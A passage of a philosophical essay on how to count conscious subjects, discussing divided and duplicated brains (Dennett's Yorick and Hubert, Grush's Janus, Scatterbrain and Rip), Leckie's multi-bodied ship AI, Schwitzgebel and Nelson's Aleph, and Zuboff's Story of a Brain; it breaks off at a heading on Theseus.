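There may be no exact date. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, use "conscious subject" narrowly, for a bundle of experiences that are all had together. They take a case from the philosopher Luke Roelofs, in which someone slowly joins two separate brains, one neural connection at a time, until they form a single subject. There are four possibilities:

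1. The number of subjects is the same throughout.
2. There are never any subjects.
3. The number drops from two to one at a particular connection.
4. The number changes gradually, so that for a while it is neither one nor two.

Only radical panpsychists, who think every collection of things has experiences, would accept the first option, and only people who deny that there are conscious subjects would accept the second. Under the third, one tiny connection would make the difference between two subjects and one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find that unbelievable, and point out that their opponents have to say it happens in every possible series of this kind. Rejecting these three options leaves them with the fourth.

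They illustrate the middle of the series with two aliens. At first the aliens' brains share a small piece of tissue, and each alien has a million experiences of its own plus one in common, the faint sound of a distant motor. There seem to be two subjects. Later the brains share a million experiences, and only a green dot on the far left and a red dot on the far right remain separate, which looks like one subject, very slightly divided. Somewhere in between, neither one nor two is the right number of subjects.

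Divergence differs from this case because Raid's two brains are never connected to each other. Someone who counts brains gets two at the beginning and two at the end, so there is no gradual change to explain. The argument is a bigger problem for pure theorists, who say that there is one subject before the divergence and two after. No second in the twenty minutes calculated earlier is a plausible moment for a new person to appear, so a pure theorist should probably say that for a while there is neither one Raid nor two.

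That period could last a long time. After the quarrel, Raid's brains still receive the same sights, sounds and tastes. If matching contents made their experiences a single set before, it's hard to see why the experiences that still match should now be separate. A pure theorist might then have to say that the narrator and his passenger were something between one subject and two for the whole two weeks, and would stay that way until one of them got another body. The passenger, who had his own opinions about everything the narrator did, would find this hard to accept.

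Many people will say that a number of subjects between one and two is inconceivable, since nobody can imagine what it would be like to be such a subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that asking us to imagine this is contradictory, because we would have to bring into one unified experience things that are, by hypothesis, not fully unified. Their reply answers the objection but doesn't show that any such subjects exist. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, always gives a whole number, but they think it does so only by drawing implausibly sharp lines, where a tiny change in structure can greatly change the count.

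### Which of them is the original

The two men in the story can't both have the body, so it would help to know which of them is really Dennett. The narrator has already thought of two rules. One favors Yorick, the original brain, because its claim is older, and the other favors whichever brain has been running the body.

*Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025) supports something like Yorick's claim. It argues that it is rational to believe people could survive having their brains gradually replaced but not being scanned and copied. Hubert is a copy, so on this view Yorick is Dennett, and Hubert is a new person with Dennett's quasi-memories.

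Neither rule would help the two men work out who they are. The switch positions have no labels, and the new speaker says he has no idea whether his brain is Yorick or Hubert. Both men remember the same childhood, so someone in Houston would have to trace the wires to find out which brain is whose.

Wiley rejects both rules in favour of branching identity, the view that both men are continuations of the narrator and neither is the original. On this view, only their hardware can be older or newer. Wiley compares the split to mitosis, in which one cell divides into two of equal standing.

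Wiley argues that an unbroken stream of consciousness doesn't show that the person in the old brain is the original, even if the copy suddenly finds himself somewhere else. Wiley imagines copying a person who is awake. The copy's surroundings look just like the room he remembers, so he notices no change, while the person with the old brain is wearing a virtual reality headset that suddenly shows a different place. Now the copy's experience is smooth, and the other man seems to have jumped. If smoothness decided who was the original, changing the view would change who that was. Yorick and Hubert see exactly the same things throughout, so neither could claim to be the original because the other had seemed to jump.

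Another objection is that the copy's memories are false, because he wasn't there for the events he remembers. Wiley replies that the molecules in your eyes that caught the light at the Grand Canyon years ago are gone, but your memory of the view is still yours. Neither man in the story has the eyes that saw Dennett's childhood, since Fortinbras is a different body.

Branching identity seems to make two people identical to one, which is impossible. Wiley avoids this by making personal identity run only backwards in time. Each of the two men can say that he was the narrator, but it is a mistake to ask which of them the narrator became. Parfit (1993) makes the related point that psychological continuity passes along a chain only if we follow it in one direction in time. Both men are continuous with the narrator but need not be continuous with each other.

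Wiley's view is consistent, but a relation that runs only one way is not numerical identity. It is close to the continuity that Parfit thought mattered more than identity, and Wiley keeps the word "identity" partly because people are so used to it. The view also leaves out a question people need to ask. Suppose that before building Hubert, the technicians had warned the narrator that one of the two brains would spend two weeks as a passenger. He would have wanted to know whether he would be the passenger. On Wiley's view, he can ask only how the later people will regard him, and both will remember being him.

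Wiley's practical advice for a similar case is that someone who can't bear one of the outcomes should choose a procedure that produces only the other. Here, that would mean not running a spare. The advice is good, but the narrator could follow it only by caring in advance about what happens to both men, which means looking forwards.

### Who is responsible, and what the passenger is owed

Suppose the man in control had robbed a bank during the two weeks. With Dennett's switch, the passenger is not to blame, because he neither wanted the robbery nor could stop it. Other output rules divide the blame differently. With an AND gate, both brains are to blame, because either could have prevented the robbery by not sending the command. But if they see a child drowning and only one tries to jump in, the body stands still. The other brain is entirely to blame, though no witness could tell which one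 that was. With an OR gate, one brain can rob the bank while the other struggles to stop. With averaging, the body may do something that neither brain commanded, as when Raid walks into the tree.

A robbery committed a month earlier, while the brains were in step, is harder to judge. If there were already two subjects, the passenger planned the crime and sent every command for it, but his commands had no effect. He is like a gunman who pulls the trigger of an empty gun just as someone else fires a loaded one. He meant to commit the crime, and only luck prevented him. If the robbery took place before the copying, both men remember committing it, and on a branching view both were the robber.

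Punishment is no simpler, because locking up Fortinbras would also confine an innocent passenger. A court could instead have someone flip the switch, making the robber the passenger and freeing the innocent man. But the speaker calls being the passenger purgatory, and two weeks of it brought him close to a nervous breakdown, so it may be a worse punishment than prison.

The speaker promises, with the audience as his witnesses, to treat his own passenger well. He compares himself to an expectant mother because he is now eating for two. After the talk they will fly to Houston to get one of them another body, and if both want this one, the project director will flip a coin.

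A coin toss is fair to two people with equal claims, and it avoids having to decide who is the original. But the passenger, who hears every word, can't say what he wants or object to the coin toss unless the speaker flips the switch and trusts him to flip it back.

The passenger should first be given a way to speak. This wouldn't be difficult, because his brain is still sending commands to a mouth, and Houston could send them to a loudspeaker. An alarm that detected drift between the brains would have been even easier. Before the Tulsa mission, the team compared the two brains' outputs for weeks. If they had left the comparison running, as the shuttle's engineers did, they would have caught the drift almost as soon as it affected what either brain was trying to do. Instead, the narrator tested the brains by flipping the switch every few months, so a passenger whose trouble began just after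 a test could have waited months for the next one.

Another way to end the conflict would be to reset one brain to match the other. That would erase two weeks of one man's life, and if those weeks made him a separate person, it might kill him. (Combining the two sets of memories is a different proposal, which comes later.)

It is also possible that nobody suffered during those two weeks, if John Searle is right that a computer can't have a mind and the passenger was Hubert. But in that case the flip has put a mindless program in charge of the body and made Yorick, who can certainly suffer, the passenger. The speech to the audience would be the same either way. Since neither the speaker nor his passenger knows which brain he has, both have a reason to want the passenger treated as someone who can suffer.

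Until a second body is ready, they could take turns with this one. They would need no new equipment, but at the end of each turn the man in control would have to flip the switch himself, knowing that he would then depend on the other to flip it back.

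## One brain running two bodies

Raid has two brains and one body. Grush also imagines the reverse, a subject called Janus, who has one brain and two bodies. One body is on Earth and the other is on Twin Earth, a distant planet where everything looks and happens just as it does here. The brain floats halfway between them, at what Grush calls Middle Earth. Equipment sends each of the brain's commands to both bodies and combines the signals from their two sets of senses into one set for the brain.

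While the two planets match, Janus leads an ordinary life. When she decides to pick up an apple, each of her bodies picks one up, and she sees and feels only one apple. The volunteers who had the illusion of owning two bodies could see both, but nothing in Janus's experience suggests that she has a second.

On a brain-based view, there is one subject because there is one brain. A pure functionalist counts subjects by interface, so Janus's two bodies make two subjects. Grush supports this with the example of an alarm clock on a bed that straddles a time-zone boundary. A single ring wakes one sleeper at eight for a nine o'clock meeting and the other at nine for a ten o'clock meeting. If one clock can do two jobs at once, perhaps one brain can too. For a content-based theorist, the number of subjects depends on what Janus's thoughts are about.

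### What Janus's thoughts are about

The philosopher Hilary Putnam invented Twin Earth to show that what people think about depends partly on their surroundings. The liquid in Twin Earth's lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is a different chemical, XYZ. Grush and his duplicate there, Rico, both think "water quenches thirst", and the thought sends both of them to the tap. Philosophers call what the two thoughts share their narrow content. The thoughts differ in their wide content, which is what they are about. Grush's thought is about H2O and Rico's is about XYZ, because those are the liquids each has dealt with. Wide content depends on what caused the thought, so nobody could discover it by examining the brain alone.

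Both liquids cause Janus's thoughts about water. Grush explores what follows by describing an odd photograph. One camera takes a negative of an apple, and another camera takes a negative of a matching apple somewhere else. A print shop projects both negatives onto one sheet of paper, and the print looks just like a print from either negative alone. Grush sees three possible answers to the question of which apple it is a photograph of:

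- **Neither.** A photograph has to come from a single object, and this one doesn't.
- **Both.** It is one photograph of two apples, like a picture of two panes of clear glass, one behind the other.
- **Each.** There are two photographs on one sheet of paper.

If the answer is "neither", Janus's brain produces a story about nobody, and there is no proper subject. Grush treats narrow content as a function, a rule that takes a person's surroundings and returns thoughts about the things in them. The function takes only one set of surroundings, but Janus's brain is connected to two, so the function returns nothing. Something in her brain would have been a subject if it had been connected to only one world.

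A similar dispute concerns names. Radulescu (2026) discusses his daughter, who used one name for two teddy bears without realising there were two, and argues that the name refers to neither. Most people don't share this intuition. *Confused terms in ordinary language* (2020) reports that untrained participants treated such names as referring to one or more objects. But even if Radulescu is right about the name, his daughter still exists and still loves her bear. Likewise, if Janus burns her tongue on two cups of coffee at once, it hurts, whether or not her thought "this coffee" picks out a cup. A failure of reference would mean there is no subject only if a subject were nothing more than a set of wide contents, and Janus's pain is a good reason to doubt that.

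If the answer is "both", Janus is one subject whose world consists of two scenes, one on top of the other. Most people imagine this when they put themselves in her place. It makes many of her beliefs false, since she thinks she is holding one apple when she is holding two. Grush also objects to the photographic version. If someone photographs the pieces of a jigsaw one at a time, each where it would go in the finished puzzle, and projects all the negatives onto one sheet, the print looks like a photograph of a finished puzzle. It isn't one, because nobody assembled the puzzle. But it could still be a photograph of the pieces, so Janus could still be seeing both apples, though not as a pair.

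If the answer is "each", two subjects share the brain, and the function returns one set of thoughts about Earth and another about Twin Earth. Grush calls the subjects Janus-A and Janus-B. Their beliefs are true, because each thinks she is holding one apple and each is. For the photographic version, Grush argues that if the shop had projected an apple and a sunny mountainside onto one sheet, we would say it held two photographs, and that making the two negatives match shouldn't reduce the number.

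### When the bacon slips

Grush then has Janus reach for a sixth slice of bacon. Her hand on Earth picks it up, but on Twin Earth the slice slips from her fingers. What she experiences next depends on how the equipment combines the signals. The possible rules for combining them are the same as the output rules for Raid.

Suppose that a tenth of the nerve fibres from each body are firing at any moment. While the bodies match, the same fibres fire in both, and every rule gives the brain a normal signal. If the two scenes had nothing to do with each other, the brain would receive something very different:

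| Rule | Fibres firing when the scenes match | Fibres firing when the scenes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| AND (both bodies must send the signal) | 10% | 1% |
| OR (either body is enough) | 10% | 19% |
| Averaging | 10% | 1% at full strength, 18% at half strength |

Just after the slip, the two kitchens are still nearly identical. With AND, most of the signals about the hand and the bacon disappear, but the rest of the kitchen stays. With OR, Janus sees a hand holding a slice and, in the same place, an empty hand above a falling slice. With averaging, she sees both hands faintly, and her sense of posture becomes unreliable. If one elbow is straight and the other is bent at a right angle, the average is a half-bent elbow, which neither body has.

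Averaging, which could cancel out Raid's small errors of aim, would mislead Janus. If one of her hands is a centimetre to the left of a cup's handle and the other a centimetre to the right, the average puts her hand on the handle, so she stops correcting and both hands miss.

Janus's corrections also go to both bodies. If one stumbles and she puts out a foot to stop it falling, the other takes a step it didn't need and may walk into the table. Raid's shared senses help bring her brains back into sync, but nothing does this for Janus's bodies.

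Grush finds it natural to say that there was one Janus all along, and that she has just discovered that her world is double. A pure content-based theorist has to say that there were, and still are, two subjects, each now hallucinating. Janus-A sees the hand that is holding the bacon and hallucinates the empty one, while Janus-B does the reverse. Grush calls this position slippery, isn't sure it will hold up, and asks readers to treat the passage as "written in pencil".

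There are two good reasons for his doubt. First, Janus's brain compares the images it receives, whereas a sheet of photographic paper does nothing with the images on it. Second, when she thinks "those two hands don't match", a hand on each planet has caused the thought, and the links to both are equally reliable. The theory of wide content that implied she was two subjects also implies that this thought is about both hands, so it seems to belong to someone in touch with both worlds.

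The other reason is that the brain makes only one decision at a time. Suppose Janus decides to look after the body on Earth and ignore the other. This is sensible for Janus-A, but for Janus-B the same event in the same brain is a decision to abandon her own body for the sake of a hallucination.

A pure content-based theorist could say instead that there were two subjects before the slip and one afterwards. Dropping a slice of bacon would then turn two people into one, just as a quarrel over bacon turned one Raid into two. Grush was fairly convinced of the pure content-based theory at the start of his paper, but by the end he was considering whether hardware should help determine the number of subjects, which would make Janus one subject throughout.

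### A mind with many bodies

Much of Janus's trouble comes from the equipment that combines her signals. In *The second-body problem*, the essayist dkl9 (2025) instead connects each body to a different region of the brain. If the brain could adapt, its owner would feel both bodies at once, move them separately and have one set of abstract thoughts. The bodies could then be in different cities without confusing their owner, and there would be little reason to count more than one subject.

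The narrator of Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice* (2013) runs many bodies instead of two. It is the artificial intelligence of a military spaceship, the Justice of Toren, and it also runs human bodies, called ancillaries, that the empire took from conquered peoples. One unit, One Esk, has twenty. The narrator describes standing at the entrance of a house, inside a temple forty metres away and in the square outside, and says "I" each time. Dennett's narrator, on his way to Tulsa, could be in two places only in the sense that parts of him were, but Leckie's ship has a point of view in each place, so its "here" is ambiguous until it specifies a body.

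The ship's unity is imperfect even while all the links work. Töyrylä (2020) traces the signs in *I Might As Well Be Human. But I'm Not*, a thesis on the trilogy that the novel begins. One Esk loves singing, which the rest of the ship only tolerates. When the empire's ruler orders the ship to kill an officer One Esk is devoted to, the ship obeys, and then one of its bodies shoots the ruler. The ruler, who also has many bodies, is secretly at war with herself. Looking back, the narrator doubts that its own division happened at any one moment and describes it as "always possible, always potential".

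None of this is evidence, because a novelist can decide how many minds her characters have, but it gives philosophers a useful case. In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) adapt it by imagining a computer called Aleph that orbits a planet and is in constant contact with 200 robots on the surface. They assume that computers can be conscious and that what matters is how a system processes information.

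The number of minds depends on where the thinking happens and how closely Aleph and the robots are linked. If the robots only relay sights and sounds to Aleph, there is one mind with many senses. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only passes on messages, there are 200 minds. If both think a great deal but exchange little information, there are 201. If the links are so fast and rich that it hardly matters where the thinking happens, there is one mind. Schwitzgebel and Nelson are interested in systems that fall between the last two cases.

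In one example, twenty robots look at a field of flowers. Sixteen judge that half are blue, and four judge that 70 per cent are. Aleph might accept the majority's figure or take a weighted average, which is 54 per cent. It sends its answer back, and the four dissenters might accept it or settle on a figure in between. Plans compete in the same way. If a robot wants to pick one flower and Aleph wants it to pick another, the stronger plan wins, wherever it came from.

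### Introspection or conversation

Suppose Aleph checks what one of the dissenting robots now believes about the flowers. Schwitzgebel and Nelson define introspection as a process by which one comes to represent one's own mind. The check is therefore introspection if Aleph and the robot are one mind, like asking yourself whether you still believe something, and communication if they are two. If it is indeterminate whether they are one mind or two, it is also indeterminate whether Aleph is introspecting or communicating.

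People often infer their own beliefs and motives, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson note, even though we seem to know our own minds directly and other people's by inference. An indirect check could therefore still be introspection, so the process alone may not distinguish introspection from learning about someone else's mind.

They also consider a system in which each robot has a mind and the whole system has another. The larger mind could introspect by having the robots talk to each other, and it might feel their disagreement as ambivalence.

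All this depends on the number of minds sometimes being neither clearly one nor clearly 201. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's main argument for this is the gradual series discussed under Raid, in which no single connection between separate minds seems enough to change how many there are. One reply is that gradual changes can have sudden effects, as when cooling water freezes. They accept that this could happen in some systems, but see no reason why it should happen in all of them, at exactly the point where the count changes.

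Another reply is that experiences always belong to a definite number of subjects, however gradually the machinery changes. One objection uses a thought experiment in which a box does nearly all the thinking for 200 robots. Each robot has 999,999 experiences that arise in the box and one that arises in its own circuits, a barely noticeable shape at the edge of its vision. A switch turns the shapes off. If 200 minds then become one, the loss of some faint shapes has made a huge difference. If there are still 200, the same processors are producing 200 identical sets of experiences. Bostrom's argument for counting identical experiences separately doesn't support a count of 200 here, because it concerned separate brains.

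This is a strong argument against counting minds by their experiences or by how they process information. It doesn't affect someone who counts minds by counting bodies, since Schwitzgebel and Nelson simply assume that view is false.

### When a body loses contact

One night in Leckie's novel, the links between One Esk's twenty bodies fail. The narrator describes the bodies as "blind, deaf, immobile", meaning that each can see only through its own eyes and move only itself. They keep working, though, and one of them wakes the head priest, who raises the alarm.

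Janus's bodies couldn't do this. If her links failed, both would collapse, and neither would contain a subject. A robot that can keep its balance and open a jar without help is an intermediate case, but those abilities are little reason to think it is a subject. If Schwitzgebel and Nelson's assumptions are right, a robot that can also recognise a friend, remember yesterday and worry about the lost signal has as good a claim to be a subject as Aleph does.

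No particular amount of local processing marks the boundary between one animal and several. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014), Schwitzgebel imagines sea creatures about as intelligent as rabbits, whose thinking goes on in a thousand detachable limbs. At first, light signals keep the limbs working together as one animal wherever they swim. Over many generations, the limbs learn to feed and look after themselves, until the central body does little except produce more of them. He sees no sharp line between the single animal and the colony.

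A body that is a subject after losing contact with the others need not have been one before. One Esk's bodies can manage alone, but this doesn't show that there were twenty subjects before they lost contact. Their ability to manage alone matters for counting the subjects after the break, but for the count before it, what matters is how closely the bodies were connected.

Some theories imply that the change would be abrupt. Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory, holds that when one potentially conscious system is part of another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious. On this rule, a capable robot would have no experiences of its own until its link to Aleph weakened past a certain point. Schwitzgebel objects that, by the same rule, one more ballot in a big enough election could make every voter unconscious, though they would go on talking as before.

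Whether the newly isolated subject is the old one depends on which memories it has. If all the memories are in Aleph, the robot that loses contact has skills but no past, so it is not the old subject. If the robot has its own copy, both it and Aleph are continuous with the earlier mind, which makes this a case of fission. Leckie's narrator falls between these cases. Nineteen years after the ship's destruction, it survives as a single body and can no longer tell how much of itself it remembers.

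Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask whether a robot that jumps into a volcano on Aleph's instructions is a person committing suicide on command or a limb that Aleph is sacrificing. If the crater walls blocked the signal between them, the robot could change during the fall from a limb into a separate person who was about to die.

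## A brain divided into distant parts

If radio can connect Vera's brain in Lyon to her body in Geneva, it could also connect her left hemisphere in Lyon to her right hemisphere in Rome, and there seems to be no reason to stop at two pieces. Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) takes this division to its extreme in a fable that is also a step-by-step argument. Each step drops one condition that normally accompanies an experience, and someone who accepted the previous step will find it hard to reject the next.

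### Zuboff's story

A rich young man learns that a rot is destroying his whole body except his nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a nutrient bath and use electrodes to make it fire as it would in pleasant situations. They believe that the activity of a person's nervous system determines whether he has an experience and what it is like. They think that if his brain fires exactly as it would when he looks through a hole in the ice on a pond, he sees the pond.

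One night a drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. Healing would take two months, so a friend named Bert suggests joining the cut connections with fine wires. Another friend, Cassander, objects that they have already decided an experience needs neither a body nor a pond, and are now treating the closeness of the hemispheres as unnecessary too. He suggests that a whole-brain experience may require the hemispheres to be close together. The others reply that no part of the brain that produces thought or speech would register the wires. If they attached a mouth to the brain, it would tell them how much fun the man was having.

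They never build the wires, because someone points out that the crossing signals would arrive late and garble the pattern. Radio would have the same problem. The objection is weak, since a radio link across town adds only a few hundredths of a millisecond. Bert then suggests using recordings. A cartridge on each hemisphere will play it the impulses the other would have sent, at exactly the right moments. Cassander protests that this gives up the causal connection between the halves, and he gets the same reply.

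The friends then see no reason to run the two halves at the same time, so one laboratory can play its half of an experience one day and the other can play the rest another day. Cassander calls the condition they drop "synchronization". They also ignore his warning about topology, the spatial arrangement of the parts.

Ten centuries later, billions of people want to take part. Each neuron now sits in its own bath, and a person beside it fires it on schedule. The participants still fire the neurons in the right order, although they no longer have an argument for doing so.

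One of these people, Spoilar, replaces his worn-out neuron with another of the same kind. Everyone does this, since living cells constantly replace their matter anyway, so keeping the same neurons is no longer treated as necessary. Then another man's bath breaks. He will miss a firing due in five minutes, so he asks to take over one of Spoilar's later ones. Spoilar realises that his own neuron is of the same kind, so they could fire it in five minutes for the other man's experience and again later for his own. They wouldn't even need to move the bath, because the neurons' arrangement doesn't matter. He then realises that one neuron of each kind could replace all the others like it by firing repeatedly. If the order of firings doesn't matter either, each neuron would need to fire only once to produce every experience anyone could have. Such firings already happen in ordinary heads, so the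 project is pointless.

A second man, also named Spoilar, reaches the same conclusion when vandals kill many of the neurons. He looks at the people bending over the damaged baths and realizes that all the necessary firings are already happening in their heads.

The conclusion also undermines the evidence for the theory that led to it. Both men believe in neurons because of experiences they have had. If experiences require so little, theirs could exist without any laboratories, or any brains like the ones in their textbooks. The second Spoilar decides that unless Cassander was right to some extent, "physiology reduces to absurdity". The project ends, and people turn to new conclusions about experience, but the narrator says those are another story.

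Zuboff later adopted universalism, which Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* describes as the position that there is exactly one subject of experience, who is present wherever awareness occurs. Universalism wouldn't have helped the two Spoilars, because it concerns who has an experience, and their difficulty was about what it takes for an experience to occur.

### How would the neurons know?

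The friends defend every step by arguing that a change can't matter unless some part of the brain registers it. But they began by saying that the overall firing pattern was what mattered, and no neuron registers that pattern or its own place in the order of firing. Applied consistently, their rule implies that the pattern doesn't matter even in a brain that hasn't been cut.

Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter, who published the story in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981), ask whether a similar argument would show that nobody needs books, because printing the alphabet once would be enough. A letter is unaffected by the word it is in, but the order of the letters still distinguishes *Hamlet* from a spelling chart.

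The mouth doesn't help the friends either. Once recordings drive the neurons that move it, it will report whatever the recordings make it report.

Rejecting the rule blocks the argument but doesn't settle which of Cassander's conditions matter. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, the neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) separate the conditions by reworking the story with extensions of real laboratory techniques. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every impulse in every neuron of her brain. The equipment then replays the recording into the same neurons through voltage clamps, devices that hold a cell at a chosen voltage and override every other influence on it. With no light in front of her, her neurons fire exactly as before and her finger presses the button.

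Next the experimenters block all her synapses, which makes no difference to the firing. Then surgeons cut out her visual cortex, move it away and keep dividing the rest, until single neurons lie scattered across the map. Gidon and colleagues ask when she stops seeing green. They conclude that the answer depends on the theory of consciousness:

| What consciousness depends on | When she stops seeing green |
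|---|---|
| The firing of particular neurons (Crick and Koch) | Never |
| Broadcasting information across the brain (global workspace theory) | Never, unless its defenders add an assumption |
| The brain's electromagnetic field | When the surgeons move the visual cortex |
| The ability of the parts to affect one another (integrated information theory) | As soon as the replay starts |

They challenge people who choose the last answer by comparing the brain to a heart. If someone replayed the activity of every muscle cell in a heart, the heart would still pump blood, though no cell was triggering the next. They ask why the brain should be different. One answer is that heart cells all squeeze the same blood, so their efforts add up whatever set them off. Heart cells scattered far apart would pump nothing, and likewise nothing combines what the scattered neurons do.

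### Requiring real causes

The usual reply to Zuboff is that the parts of a brain must act on one another. The best defence of this reply is that something has to make a set of firings into one pattern. Billions of neurons are firing in any city at any moment, and an onlooker could pick out almost any pattern among them. Similarly, Dennett and Hofstadter imagine a man who says he has a perfect replica of Michelangelo's *David* at home, but it is a block of marble he hasn't "unpacked" yet. Whether firings cause one another doesn't depend on what an onlooker picks out. The heads round the baths may contain all the right firings, but those firings don't act on one another as they would in the young man's brain, so the second Spoilar's conclusion doesn't follow.

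The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *How much can we change the causality of the brain* (2022) gives another reason. A replayed experience couldn't change the woman, she wouldn't remember it, and no test could detect it, because her reports and brain scans would only show the recording. This is less persuasive, because a pain that someone forgets at once still hurt, and something that nobody can detect may still exist.

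Even if the reply is right, the young man's experience may not have vanished when Bert fitted the cartridges. The neurons within each hemisphere still acted on one another, and only the signals crossing between hemispheres came from a recording. So there may have been two smaller subjects, each receiving what seemed to be signals from the other half. (Surgeons have separated people's hemispheres without any recordings, as discussed later.) Further cuts would leave smaller and smaller systems, down to single neurons, which are presumably too simple to experience anything. The young man would fade out over many cuts, and the half that controlled a mouth would keep reporting his enjoyment for a while.

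How hard the reply is to accept depends on what "acting on one another" means. On one common account, neuron A causes neuron B to fire only if B wouldn't have fired without A, so causation depends partly on what would have happened in other circumstances. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, show how odd this can be with a simulated toy brain of two inputs and five neurons. Green light turned on both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light turned on one input and made one neuron fire. They recorded the response to green and replayed it through a clamp that injected current only when a neuron departed from the recording.

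The toy brain was then shown a green light with the clamp running. The clamp injected no current, because every neuron was already doing what the recording required, and from its usual causes. If the light had been red, the clamp would have forced the neurons to respond as they do to green. The clamp therefore removed every alternative response without changing what actually happened. If consciousness depends on those alternatives, switching on the clamp can reduce or end it even when the clamp injects no current.

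Integrated information theory accepts this result because it makes consciousness depend on what a system can do, so that even a brain whose neurons are all silent can be highly conscious. Others may prefer to make consciousness depend only on causes that actually operate. The woman would then see green whenever a green light was driving her neurons, whether the clamp was on or off, and would see nothing when the clamp was driving them.

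This avoids the paradox but raises another problem. Imagine a huge run of dominoes that copies one minute of her neurons' firing, with each domino knocking over those that stand for the next neurons. The causes are real, but the run could never do anything else, and few people would say that it sees green. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes a stricter test for whether a machine has the organisation that matters in a conscious brain. The machine must preserve what the brain would have done in other circumstances, and the parts that do this must also help produce what the machine actually does. The dominoes fail this test, as does a recording with idle machinery added. But the toy brain also seems to fail whenever someone switches on the clamp, so the paradox remains.

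Researchers may one day have to choose between these positions. Gidon and colleagues point out that if replaying the activity of a brain in agony preserves the experience, an animal in such an experiment needs the usual protection from pain. If it doesn't, the replay prevents pain as well as an anaesthetic does, even if the animal cries out.

### Scatterbrain and processing time

Grush's next subject, Scatterbrain, has a brain in ten pieces, and the engineers preserve every causal link. If a mind needs only its causal structure, his is intact, but it is hard to say where it is. On a brain-based view, Airhead's "here" could mean the vat, but Scatterbrain has ten vats. If his "here" means the whole region that encloses them, sending a little-used piece of his brain to Mars would greatly enlarge the place he calls "here".

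Grush then places the pieces in different times, with Scatterbrain's auditory cortex working in 2215 and his visual cortex in 2715. When he watches a firework, the flash seems to come before the bang, but the brain activity for the bang happens 500 years before the activity for the flash.

Because the pieces influence one another in both directions, this requires signals that travel back in time. A piece working in 2215 can leave a recording for one in 2715, but the reply has to go back 500 years. Zuboff's scientists had no such signals, so they couldn't run the halves on different days without giving up causal connection. If signals only travel forwards in time, pieces that influence one another in both directions have to run at roughly the same time.

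If the signals can go back, the brain-based theorist can appeal to what Grush calls processing time. A band can record the parts of a four-minute song on different days, and the singer may still come in late after the bridge, even if she sang a week before the drummer played. In the same way, if Scatterbrain wakes up and spends five seconds answering a question, the first five seconds of each piece's work deal with that question, whenever that piece is working. His thoughts therefore have an order and a length.

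Grush thinks there is something deeply right about this, but he asks when, in the actual history of the universe, those five seconds take place. If they never do, Scatterbrain's mental life seems to be merely abstract. Dating the experience by one piece of his brain doesn't work, because engineers could divide that piece too. His body is the only part they can't scatter, because its halves would be in different surroundings and he could no longer function. So Grush dates the experience by the body, as a content-based theorist would. The band comparison supports him, because a song recorded in parts sounds at a definite time, when someone plays the finished mix, while Scatterbrain's pieces come together only in what his body does.

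### Rip

Grush's case of Rip, named after Rip van Winkle, shows what is involved in assigning a mind the same time as its body. Suppose every signal from your brain reaches your body three seconds late. You see a football coming and decide to duck, but your body ducks three seconds after the ball hits you. Now suppose every signal from your body also goes back three seconds in time. Your brain receives the sight of the ball three seconds early, the command to duck takes three seconds to arrive, and you duck just in time.

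Grush stretches the three seconds to a thousand years. Rip's brain works in 2015, while his body is frozen until 3015 and then walks about. He might see his brain in a jar of formaldehyde. Nobody in 3015 can kill him by attacking his brain. They can only cut him off from the world, by destroying his body or the equipment that links it to 2015.

On a brain-based view, Rip's mind is in 2015, and he sees a firework a thousand years before it goes off. On the content-based view, his mind is in 3015, because his thoughts about "now" concern what is happening then. Grush favors the content-based view but raises a problem for it. He imagines Rip lying still in a dark room, planning how to get to the fireworks, while almost no signals pass between his brain and body. The content-based view implies that a train of thought is going on in that room, although the room contains only a brainless body,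 breathing and digesting, and some idle equipment, an implication Grush calls a bitter pill.

The problem gets worse if someone destroys Rip's body just after he lies down. His brain in 2015 would still produce the same plans, and he would notice nothing until he tried to get up. A content-based theorist then has to say that the thinking happened in a room where even his body no longer existed, or that it had no date.

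### Links that fail in one direction

If the two halves of a brain run on different days, only the links from the earlier half to the later one can be preserved, unless signals can travel back in time. The friends in Zuboff's story could have run the right half on Monday, recorded the impulses it sent and played them to the left half on Tuesday. The right half would then really have affected the left, but the left could not have affected the right.

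Black holes can have the same effect on parts that are running at the same time. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole that signals can cross going in but not coming out. Sendall (2026), in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, considers theories on which a unified consciousness needs parts that affect one another in both directions within some limited time. Suppose a system of three linked parts falls in. Once the innermost part has crossed the horizon, it can receive signals from the other two but can't send any back. Sendall concludes that no unified system can have parts on both sides of the horizon. The subject may shrink to the parts on one side, become two subjects or cease to exist, even though no part is damaged, and unity can return when all three parts are inside. The number of subjects would then depend on the shape of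 spacetime as well as on the system. Sendall leaves open whether the subject inside is the same person as before.

This seems wrong for a brain that simply falls in. To someone falling freely into a large enough black hole, the horizon sweeps outwards past them at the speed of light. A signal that the innermost part sends just after crossing travels right behind the horizon and reaches the next part just after that part has crossed, so no part waits longer than normal for a reply. The horizon passes a head 15 centimetres long in half a nanosecond, about a two-millionth of the time a nerve impulse lasts.

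Sendall's conclusion does hold if the parts stay on different sides of the horizon. Suppose a spaceship hovers outside it with half of Vera's brain on board, and the other half falls in. The half on the ship soon stops getting replies. The half inside keeps receiving signals, but nothing it does affects them any longer. Tuesday's half is in the same position.

The same theories limit how large a subject can be, even far from any black hole. Sendall allows between 100 and 500 milliseconds for a signal and its reply, and says the resulting size limit is far larger than any system on Earth. That is true at 500 milliseconds, but at 100 the parts could be at most 15,000 kilometres apart, and a radio signal that followed the Earth's surface to the opposite side and back would take too long.

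### Theseus

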